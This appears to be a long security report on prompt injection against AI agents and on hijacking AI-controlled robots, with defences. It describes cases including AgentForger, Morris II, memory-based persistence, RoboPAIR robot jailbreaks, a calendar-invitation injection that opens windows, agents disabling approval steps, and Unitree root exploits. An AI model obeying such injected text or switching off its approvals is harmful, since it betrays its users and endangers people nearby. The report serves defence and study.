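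Zenity reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI removed the link feature on 8 June. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says that nobody detected any abuse. Zenity also criticised the builder for letting the text that created an agent switch off the approvals meant to restrain it. Anyone assessing a similar product should check for this separately, because an attacker who found another way to reach the builder could exploit it.

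In some cases the attacker does not need to write any instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such a weakness in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Any other browser extension could forge a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. Training Claude to recognise injected text would not help, because Anthropic wrote the task.

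### Messages between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. The second agent's developer may assume that input is safe because it comes from inside the system, but it can include text that the first agent took from a web page or an email.

Brodt and colleagues describe two early demonstrations of attacks that copy themselves by this route. In March 2024, researchers built Morris II, an injection aimed at email assistants. An assistant that processed an email containing the injection copied its instructions into outgoing messages, and the recipients' assistants retrieved them when searching stored mail. The attack could steal data and send spam from every mailbox it reached. In October 2024, other researchers demonstrated Prompt Infection, in which text from a page, PDF or email passed from agent to agent until it reached every agent in the system.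 AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread among coding agents through shared code repositories.

Agents can also affect each other through ordinary business software. In August 2025 Zenity showed that an instruction in a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, could lead Cursor to give away credentials. The person or program that creates the ticket doesn't need access to Cursor. The Jerusalem Post reports that in another demonstration, Zenity used fake service requests to make Salesforce's Einstein agent redirect customers' messages to addresses the researchers controlled.

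A vendor can block a particular message or connection, but the self-copying attacks exploit what the agents were built to do, which is to read messages and write new ones. Patching one product therefore does not secure a system that combines several.

### How one injection becomes an intrusion

Brodt and colleagues argue that many recent prompt injection attacks look more like malware than like the attacks in older accounts, which use a single trick to get a single result, such as making a chatbot reveal its instructions. They call the injected text promptware and divide such an attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security staff use to analyse conventional intrusions.

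Zenity published AgentForger after their paper appeared, but its demonstrations fit the stages well:

| Stage | What happens | In the AgentForger demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | An employee clicks the link, and the builder receives the instructions |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes a refusal, rule or approval step | The builder sets all permissions to "Never ask" |
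| Reconnaissance | The agent itself looks for useful data and tools | The agent maps the company's people, projects and channels |
| Persistence | The attack survives the end of the session | A schedule restarts the agent every five minutes |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | The agent takes its tasks from the attacker's emails |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, people or systems | Phishing messages to colleagues create more forged agents |
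| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | The agent sends out files and passwords |

An attacker may skip stages or combine them. Brodt and colleagues call the second stage "jailbreaking", though they accept that an injection needs no jailbreak if the model would carry out the request anyway. Reconnaissance, which comes before the break-in in a conventional intrusion, can come afterwards here, because the attacker can have the agent search its own surroundings to find out what it is connected to.

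An attack can persist in two ways. A poisoned email or document can remain in storage until a search happens to retrieve it, or the attacker can alter a memory that the assistant loads into every conversation. Altered memory is more dependable because the assistant loads it whatever the user asks about.

Persistence makes remote control possible if the agent also fetches text from the internet. In October 2024 researchers stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new instructions. In January 2026 an attack called Reprompt, which began with a link, made Microsoft Copilot keep fetching new instructions from the attacker's server for one session. These were the only two of the 36 cases in which the attacker kept control through prompts alone.

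An attacker has less need for such methods when the agent can run code. In attacks on the coding agent Devin and on Claude's computer-use tool, an injection led the agent to run conventional malware, which then communicated with the attacker. The attacker no longer needed the language model after that, so removing it would not have removed the intruder. Conventional security software may detect the malware, although it would not have recognised the injection.

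Brodt and colleagues find that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 covered four or more of the seven stages, but seven of the twelve from 2024 did, as did fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026. No case covered more than five. AgentForger seems to cover all seven, although Zenity showed some of them in separate demonstrations.

These figures describe what researchers have shown to be possible. They aren't evidence of what a typical attack looks like, because the survey selected prominent cases and researchers have good reason to publish their most impressive work. The stages are also counted generously. An email counts as persistence if it stays in an inbox where the assistant may find it again, so EchoLeak reaches four stages although its attacker did little beyond sending a message.

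The stages are more useful for examining a particular agent. If the clinic's assistant starts a fresh session for each email and keeps no memory, an injection can't persist. If the assistant can reply only to the patient's recorded address, it also has few ways to spread the attack or receive new orders. An injection could still produce one bad reply.

### Demonstrations, attempts in the wild and confirmed losses

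Reports on AI security often treat a successful demonstration as a criminal attack. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that data thefts had occurred before OpenAI's fix. The entry is weak evidence that anyone lost data, because it is labelled as AI-generated and Radware's own account describes only what its researchers did.

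The best evidence of the attacks people are attempting comes from searches of the public web. In April 2026 Google published a study that used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the phrases that attacks use.

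Most of the real injections were mild. Some were pranks that tried to change an assistant's tone, and others asked it to include helpful context in its summary. Some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Other site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

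Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts, so the increase may represent few pages. The study searched Common Crawl for known phrases, so it would miss attacks that use new wording and most of those on social media. It also could not cover the emails, tickets and shared files that carried most of the attacks in the demonstrations, because archives of public pages don't contain them.

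Forcepoint, another security company, reported its findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live websites. One was written to make an agent with payment powers send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete files, and a third to obtain a secret key. But a fourth was written to get a poem about corn, and a fifth combined an advertisement for the site's author with an instruction to write the word "cows". Sewani presents all ten as attacks that end in a real action but reports no agent that obeyed and no victim.

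Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, also reported injections it had found through its own monitoring. According to a second-hand summary, VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 identified 22 techniques and the first known attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Such an attack can benefit the attacker even if the agent's only power is to approve ads. Unit 42's own article includes a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples it quotes, the kind of benign instruction that Google's search had to filter out.

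Some people seem to have begun using ready-made tools, but there is not yet strong evidence of a criminal trade in them. Google found one elaborate injection that seemed to come from an automated program for improving search rankings. Sewani infers from similar wording on several sites that their owners share a template or toolkit, though they might equally have copied a well-known example from a blog. Attacks through add-ons offer clearer evidence of intent, since Zenity says it has found dozens of malicious agent skills that evaded detection. However, Zenity announced this while launching its own product, and finding malicious skills on offer does not show how many people installed them.

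Confirmed losses are much harder to find in this evidence. Brodt and colleagues identify the Freysa case of November 2024 as the first real financial harm, but Freysa was a public contest in which people paid for a chance to talk an AI agent into giving away money from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The winner persuaded it to hand over $47,000, which was a prize and not an ordinary theft. The case still shows that an agent firmly instructed never to pay can be talked into paying, and that nobody could reverse the decision afterwards.

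PulseAugur's *AI assistants targeted by prompt injection and exploited for account changes* reports that people exploited Meta's customer-service AI to change the email addresses and passwords of high-profile accounts. The report is a short machine-written summary that does not explain how they did it, so it would need confirmation from Meta or an affected user before anyone relied on it. If it is accurate, the attackers took over accounts without having to break any software, because the assistant had the power to change those details.

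The small number of confirmed losses is only limited reassurance. When an attacker tricks an assistant into misusing its access to steal data, the theft can look like normal work in the logs. Victims may not know that an email they never opened had any effect, and vendors do not always announce the flaws they fix. If a vendor reports no known abuse, a buyer should ask which records the vendor searched and whether an attack would have left a trace in them.

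## How AI-driven robots and vehicles are attacked, and how to limit the harm

An attacker who takes over a mail assistant can steal or destroy data, but one who takes over a robot can also injure someone. He can get the model to give a dangerous command, change what the machine sees or hears, or break into the ordinary software, radio links and cloud accounts around the model. A defence against one of these routes often doesn't protect against the others. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't stop an intruder who sends commands directly to the motors.

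### Persuading the model

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) showed that jailbreaks could produce harmful movement as well as harmful text. It introduced RoboPAIR, a method in which language models write the attack. One model proposes a request, the robot's model answers, and a third model scores the answer from one to ten. The first model uses the score to write a better request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, an older method for chatbots, works the same way, but its requests were often for information instead of movement, or relied on functions the robot lacked. RoboPAIR therefore shows the attacking model the robot's real functions and adds another model to check that the robot can run the resulting code.

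They tested three systems, with a different level of access to each:

- **White-box:** for Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, they had everything, including the numbers that make up the model.
- **Grey-box:** for the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with GPT-4o as its planner, they knew the system prompt and the design but could not alter the sensors or low-level controls.
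- **Black-box:** the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5, accepted only voice commands.

The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each action five times. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts on each system succeeded.

| System | Plain request | Repeated request with fewer details | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
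|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

RoboPAIR's 100 percent success rate covers different kinds of events. For Dolphins, success meant the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, and no car moved. The Go2 physically moved, but its bomb was imaginary, and "delivering" it meant walking forward a metre and sitting down. The researchers also had more than voice access in practice. They got the Go2 to recite its system prompt, used that prompt to prepare their requests on OpenAI's service, then read the requests to the robot through its phone app.

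In the simplest attack, the researchers asked the Go2 to deliver a bomb, which it usually refused to do. When they then asked it only to walk forward and sit down, it complied every time. Walking forward is harmful only if someone is in the way or the robot is carrying something dangerous. The wording of the command doesn't show whether either is true, so a useful safeguard has to use information about the robot's surroundings.

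The Go2 also had a function that turned off its obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the robot to call it, and the robot would then collide with anything in its path. Anyone listing a robot's tools should look for functions like this and remove the model's access to them.

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used voice commands to attack several frameworks in which a language model plans a robot's movements. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) summarises the three attacks. One gives the robot a new role in which the harmful request seems acceptable. Another rephrases the request so that it sounds ordinary. The third exploits the fact that a model may refuse in words and still output the steps. A tester who checks only for verbal refusals would record this as safe, so tests should examine the commands that reach the robot.

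Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave 300 unsafe instructions to an agent in a simulated home, with GPT-4o as its planner and no added protection. The harm occurred in 55 percent of cases with the new role, 48 percent with the gap between words and actions, 32 percent with the ordinary-sounding request and 50 percent with RoboPAIR. The agent finished only 65 percent of safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it could not complete the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the trends were largely the same with a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither result predicts how often these attacks would succeed against a robot on sale today.

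All these models write a plan, in words or code, which other software carries out. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) instead turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The attack success rates above don't apply to VLAs, because they measure attempts to change a written plan. Many defences don't apply either, because a VLA may not produce a plan that can be checked before the robot moves.

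Researchers have therefore begun to put the check on the movement itself. One system described in *Safe Task Completion*, called VLSA, uses control barrier functions to stop a VLA from hitting things. In the general form of this method, engineers define a quantity $h(x)$ for each state $x$ of the robot, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

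$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot comes to the margin, the more slowly it may approach, and at the margin it may not approach at all. The filter works in the same way whether a jailbreak or an honest mistake produced the command. But it protects only against collisions with obstacles that the sensors have detected. It would not stop an arm from pouring bleach into a kettle.

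### Changing what the machine sees, hears or reads

The attackers in these tests could give the robot instructions directly. An outsider without that access may still be able to attack a machine by placing text where the machine will read it.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated this with household devices. The victim used Google's assistant, which runs on Gemini and can control equipment through Google Home. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, which the assistant read when the victim asked about upcoming events. In one example, part of the title imitated the end of the calendar data, so that the words after it would look like real instructions. The instructions were to open a window the next time the user typed a common reply such as "thanks".

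Because of the delay, a safeguard that only checked for a recent message from the user before operating a device would have found one and allowed the action. Asking the user to approve the specific action, in this case opening the window, would give them a chance to notice that they had not requested it.

Brodt and colleagues note that the attack may fail, because the assistant has to retrieve the poisoned entry first. They also describe a version that opened a video call to watch the victim. The inventory for a home assistant should therefore cover its cameras and microphones as well as its actuators, the parts that turn a command into physical movement or force, such as a window motor or a valve.

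Printed words pose the same problem for a robot with a camera. If its model can read text in images, every sign, label and screen in view is untrusted content, and an attacker needs only a printer. The success rates above don't measure this danger, because Wang and colleagues tested attacks that changed the instruction but not the surroundings.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt that a camera would solve the problem. The researchers tested two safety checkers, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, with and without the robot's camera view. When Llama Guard checked the plan, it missed 44 percent of attacks from text alone and 66 percent when it was also given the image. When EMBGuard checked the request before planning began, its misses rose from 33 to 64 percent with the image. The researchers suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous request look safer. They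 add that attackers could also use the images themselves to attack the system, which they did not try.

Before letting a robot work around the public, its owner can put up signs with harmless instructions along its route and see whether its plan changes. If the plan changes, the robot is unfit to work where strangers can post text. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because a determined attacker would try many wordings.

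Attackers can also use sound, either to give commands or to disturb sensors. A robot that takes voice commands may obey anyone within earshot unless it checks who is speaking. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Son and colleagues of drones whose gyroscopes, which sense rotation, respond to deliberate noise. It also cites experiments from the same year in which Petit and colleagues remotely attacked the cameras and laser distance sensors of automated vehicles. These attacks on sensors would also affect a machine with no AI model, so training the model is not a remedy. Comparing readings from different types of sensor and slowing down when they disagree helps, although an attacker might disturb more than one.

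### Breaking the software, radio links and cloud accounts

Most of the recent public evidence on this third route concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. Many of the attacks didn't involve a language model. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that two researchers found an apparent back door in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, through which anyone could spy on customers around the world.

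A second problem appeared that September. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw gave an attacker root access, meaning full control of the robot's operating system. The researchers said that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw* (2025) reports that the company said on 29 September it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update.

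#### What the G1 audit found

Makris and Finisterre also audited the G1 with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics. They found that Unitree used the same encryption keys on every unit, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them against the rest. They also found that the robot sent reports to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator.

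The audit calls this covert surveillance, but its evidence is incomplete. The reports the researchers captured over ten minutes contained battery readings, joint temperatures, the robot's orientation and the state of its software. The robot also sent audio, video and laser scans unencrypted over the local network, where anyone connected could collect them, but the researchers could not confirm that these left the building. They measured about 1 megabit per second on one outside connection, thousands of times what the captured reports would need, and did not say what explained the difference. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, goes further and writes that researchers have shown commercial robots covertly sending audio and video to China. This audit does not settle that claim, but a buyer with a sensitive site should still block the robot's outside connections.

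In a second experiment, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed an AI agent built for security testing on the G1 itself. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud service, but the researchers chose not to complete them. An intruder could use a robot in the same way, as a computer already inside the owner's network.

#### Laflamme's findings on the Go2 and G1

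Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, has since published two further sets of flaws. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how he and a colleague bought one Go2 and found two ways to run their own code on it with root access. In the first, they used the robot's internal messaging system, which accepted programs without a login. In the second, they altered a set of ready-made actions in the owner's phone app. In both cases, pressing a button on the ordinary controller started the planted code, so the attack could still work after the attacker had left.

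His later work, UniBLEed, covers two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 for research and teaching. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that one flaw gives root access to someone connected to the robot by cable or through its own Wi-Fi. Through the other, an attacker could take control of the robot wirelessly, starting over Bluetooth. The robot would send an encrypted key to any nearby device, and Unitree's cloud service would decrypt that key for any customer without checking who owned the robot.

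| CVE number | Affected firmware | What the attacker needed | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU version | Access to the robot's internal messages | The first attack failed on the standard 1.1.11; the flaw will probably remain in the EDU version |
| CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 | Access to the phone app's stored data | Unitree says that 1.1.13 fixes it |
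| CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU through 1.5.2 | A cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi | No confirmed fixed version by 28 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU through 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range and the robot's key | Unitree fixed the cloud check in July 2026; no confirmed fixed firmware by 28 August |

In December 2025, Unitree described a fix for the second Go2 flaw to Laflamme. He did not retest it, and he thinks earlier versions and other models may have the same weaknesses. Xakep, a Russian computer-security magazine, reports that Laflamme confirmed the G1 flaws on firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and reproduced them on four robots. The catalogue entries from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), cover all versions up to 1.5.2.

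He also showed that one hijacked G1 could attack another, but he tried this with only two robots in the same room. The test is strong evidence that an infection can spread between robots, but only weak evidence of how far it would travel through a warehouse. Unitree has since made such an attack harder by changing its cloud service. According to Xakep, an attacker now needs either the account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Keys stolen before July are therefore still a danger.

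The company had also prepared patches for most of the remaining problems but had not said whether they were in firmware that customers could install. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) likewise identified no confirmed fixed version. Until Unitree names one, having the latest update installed does not show whether a particular G1 is safe.

Root access gives an intruder control of the computer that runs the G1's motors, camera and speaker. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could turn off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

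#### A spoken sentence that led to full control

Researchers at the security company Darknavy combined the first and third routes. In the summary of the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu reports that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid and led to root access. By also exploiting a flaw in the cloud service, the team could take over any internet-connected Unitree robot.

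Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes a hacked humanoid robot that stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at a journalist swinging its fist. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* relays an account of another demonstration, which OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* places at the GEEKCon event in Shanghai. The hijacked robot used short-range radio to infect a second robot that was offline, and a robot then struck a mannequin.

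These were staged demonstrations by people who had studied the robots in advance. A Darknavy researcher also told Qiao about an out-of-control robot that had injured a worker's foot and a robot dog that ran into children at an exhibition in Beijing. He did not say that an attacker caused either accident. The accidents are still relevant because the same physical limits protect people from both hijacked and faulty robots.

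Other makers' robots may be no safer. The Darknavy team took over a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour, and Qiao found that the company and several others had no security department. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticize the G1 but call its security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot.

### Stops and force limits outside the computer

In Darknavy's demonstration, the official controller stopped working. If the emergency stop is a button on that controller or a message to the robot's main computer, it can fail when someone needs it. An independent stop cuts power to the motors or applies a brake through a circuit that the main computer cannot override.

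Limits on speed and force need the same independence. The Go2's language model could turn off its obstacle avoidance software, and an intruder with root access to the G1 can disable its collision detection. Engineers can choose weaker motors, fit a clutch that slips under load, or set limits in a separate motor controller that accepts no changes from the main computer. A fence that cuts the power when someone opens its gate also works regardless of what the software does.

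A buyer can ask the vendor what would still limit the machine's speed, force and reach if an attacker had root access to every networked computer in it. The owner should then test the emergency stop by pressing it while the software is commanding movement. For the warehouse arm that reads parcel labels, this test matters more than any vendor promise about how the model handles misleading text.

Physical limits have gaps of their own:

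- Cutting the power may not be safe in itself. A humanoid can fall on someone, a car needs to brake and a drone needs to land, so engineers have to design a safe stop for each machine.
- A person has to be close enough to press the button and must notice the problem in time.
- A force limit does not make a knife or a pan of hot oil safe.
- A slow, weak robot can still block an emergency exit or film the room.

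### A checker between the plan and the movement

A physical limit applies equally to useful and harmful movements made at the same speed. A guardrail is meant to distinguish between them by checking the robot's plan before the robot acts on it.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guardrail called RoboGuard for robots whose language model writes a plan. It works in three steps:

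1. The designer writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. While the robot works, a separate language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, and turns them into constraints for that place. It never sees the user's request, so the user cannot jailbreak it directly.
3. Ordinary software tests the plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that does not.

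The constraints use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, one constraint could be

$$\phi^{(1)} = \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathrm{goto}(\text{region 2})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". RoboGuard joins all its constraints with "and" ($\wedge$):

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

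The researchers prove that the last step never releases a plan that violates $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. The failures came from the language model that writes the constraints, which the proof doesn't cover. In some tests, for instance, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

In simulation, RoboPAIR led to unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of attempts without the RoboGuard guardrail and 2.3 percent with it. The figure rose to 5.2 percent when the researchers designed the attack against RoboGuard itself and gave the attacker full access to the guardrail's internal state. On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all its attempts at 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot still completed every safe task in both settings, although the researchers used only ten.

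Wang and colleagues later found the same guardrail much less effective. In their simulated home, harm occurred in 24 percent of attacks with RoboGuard and 48 percent without any guardrail. The setting probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results. RoboGuard's designers tested it mainly on where a robot goes and whom it endangers, while the household tasks included fire, poisoning and electric shocks.

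Some of Wang and colleagues' figures for RoboGuard are hard to reconcile. They report that it intervened in only 18 percent of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, which is more than those interventions could prevent. The researchers credit the way RoboGuard sends rejected plans back for revision, but each such rejection should count as an intervention. Their test gives good reason to doubt that the original 2.3 percent holds elsewhere, but 24 percent is not a reliable replacement.

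A stricter checker can make the robot useless. *RoboSafe* (2025) reported that its checker cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak to 5.22 percent with negligible delay. When Wang and colleagues tested RoboSafe, they found nearly the same level of protection, with harm in 5.75 percent of attacks, but it also blocked 91 percent of safe instructions and made tasks take more than four times as long.

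A text-only version of Llama Guard, which checked the request before planning began, was a better compromise in the same test. The checker wrongly blocked fewer than 3 percent of safe instructions and added little delay, but harm occurred in 20 percent of attacks. That rate is still far too high for a machine that can injure people, so the checker could only supplement physical limits.

No checker of this kind helps if its map of the surroundings is wrong. RoboGuard's designers accept that a badly compromised map would defeat it. In their real-world test, RoboGuard let the robot explore freely until a person appeared on the map, and only then created a rule to protect that person. If a sensor attack keeps someone off the map, RoboGuard won't create that rule. If the mapping software copies text from signs into the map, an outsider's words could also reach the model that the designers shielded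 from the user.

An intruder with root access can bypass the checker by sending commands straight to the motors. The designer can make this harder by running the checker on a separate computer through which every motor command must pass.

### Separate networks and signed updates

Recorded Future advises companies to treat a robot as a networked computer with cameras, microphones, radios and motors, and to plan for having to take a whole fleet offline. This advice implies giving robots their own network, with access only to the few services they need. That would have made it easy to block the reports that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found, and would leave an intruder on the robot little else to attack.

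Keeping a robot on a separate network does not stop an attack that arrives by Bluetooth or voice. The second robot in Darknavy's demonstration was offline when the first one infected it. The G1 also runs its own Wi-Fi access point, which a nearby attacker can try to join without using the company's network. The owner should switch off every radio the robot does not need, and keep robots that must use Bluetooth away from public areas. If the owner blocks the cloud service, the robot may lose its voice assistant and security updates.

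Updates need protection because whoever can replace a robot's software controls the robot. The manufacturer can digitally sign each update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, which cannot produce new signatures.

Encrypting updates fails to protect them if the robot contains the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes this problem in Unitree's products. An attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update so that the robot would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every robot that Unitree offered on 26 February 2026, though at that time nobody had published a way to insert a false update into the delivery process.

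A valid signature shows only who released the software. The manufacturer can sign a program that contains a flaw like those Laflamme found, or a back door like the one on the Go1. Signing also does not protect a robot whose owner has not installed a fix, or whose maker has not released one.

### Guidance for industrial control

Factories, power stations and waterworks use operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators who want to add AI to these systems. According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), the first of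 the four principles is that operators should understand the particular risks of AI in these systems before they rely on it.

One of CISA's two examples of these risks is drift, in which a model of an industrial process becomes less accurate over time. A model that recommends valve settings, for instance, may have learned from data on pumps that have since worn out. Network separation and signed updates would not help because no attacker is involved, so the operator has to keep comparing the model's predictions with what the plant actually does.

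The other risk is that AI could lead to someone or something bypassing a safety process. If a plant has a separate system that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, the AI should not be able to change the threshold or silence the alarm. The shutdown system would then limit the damage from an injected instruction, a drifting model or a stolen password. It would not prevent harm that occurs at pressures below the threshold, such as a batch of badly treated water. The plant would need a separate measurement to detect that.

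## Making models resist injected instructions, and testing whether they do

A separate shutdown system can stop a boiler whatever an AI model recommends. A mail assistant rarely has an equivalent, because it would send a stolen file with the same tool it uses for ordinary attachments. Developers have therefore tried to make the model ignore strangers' instructions, or to catch those instructions before the model reads them. These defences make known attacks fail far more often. How well they work against someone who has studied them is harder to measure, and a buyer usually has only the vendor's figures.

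### Training a model to rank its sources

AI companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of authority among the parts of the context window. The developer's system prompt ranks above the user's message, and text that a tool returns ranks below both. The companies train the model on many conversations in which a lower-ranked part contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

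*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) summarises two of the published methods that deal only with the distinction between instructions and data. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of a fixed format and trains the model to keep them apart. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the legitimate instruction over the one that follows an injected instruction.

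The model still has to judge from the text itself who is speaking, and an attacker can exploit that. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) presented their injected text as a follow-up request from the user named in the system prompt.

Ranking by source can also go wrong when a stranger's text arrives through a trusted channel. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection test it reports. It also states that, in one respect, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), an article on a small technology site, the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves.

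A likely explanation is that pasted text sits inside the user's message, so the model gives it the user's authority. If the clinic in the earlier example took away its assistant's inbox tool and had staff paste emails into the chat instead, the model would be less able to resist instructions injected into those emails.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model, adds the successful attacks to the training data, and repeats the process. People once wrote most of these attacks by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated version in which an AI agent called GPT-Red writes them. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, while trying to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks.

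A model trained this way learns to resist attacks like those it has seen, but a different kind of attack may still work. A developer can check by keeping one attacker out of training and using it only in the test. OpenAI did this for jailbreaks, with a held-out attacker writing half the prompts in one set of tests. It doesn't mention a held-out attacker in its account of the injection tests. Astra's score against GPT-Red may therefore partly reflect how well it learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

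### Marking untrusted text

A company that builds an application on someone else's model can't retrain it, but can change what the model reads. Microsoft sets untrusted text apart with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In the simplest version, software puts markers before and after the outside text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Other versions insert a special character between the words or encode the whole passage, so that the text looks different throughout. Developers also repeat the user's request after the outside text, or warn the model in the system prompt to expect injections.

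These defenses are easy to add, but the markers and warnings are only more text. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into an email and continue as if the data had ended, much as the calendar invitation in the attack on Google's assistant imitated the end of the calendar entry. Choosing a random marker for each request prevents this imitation, but the model may still follow an instruction that is clearly inside the markers.

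### Screening what comes in

A classifier is a second, usually smaller, model that reads incoming text and scores how likely it is to be an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or asks a person. The classifier can miss attacks, and can also raise false alarms, which cause staff to ignore it or switch it off.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, measured both errors. Their main data came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people submitted attacks on a Microsoft test assistant for email. They scored detectors with the F1 measure,

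$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are real attacks and $R$ is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both shares are high.

When the researchers split the submissions at random into training and test sets, a detector predicted which ones would get past the assistant's defences with an F1 of 0.821. When they trained it on the challenge's first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.457. For predicting which submissions would make the assistant call a tool, the score fell from 0.527 to 0.077. A random split puts variants of the same attack in both sets, so the detector can succeed by recognising wording. An office faces attacks written after it installed its detector, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well the detector would work there.

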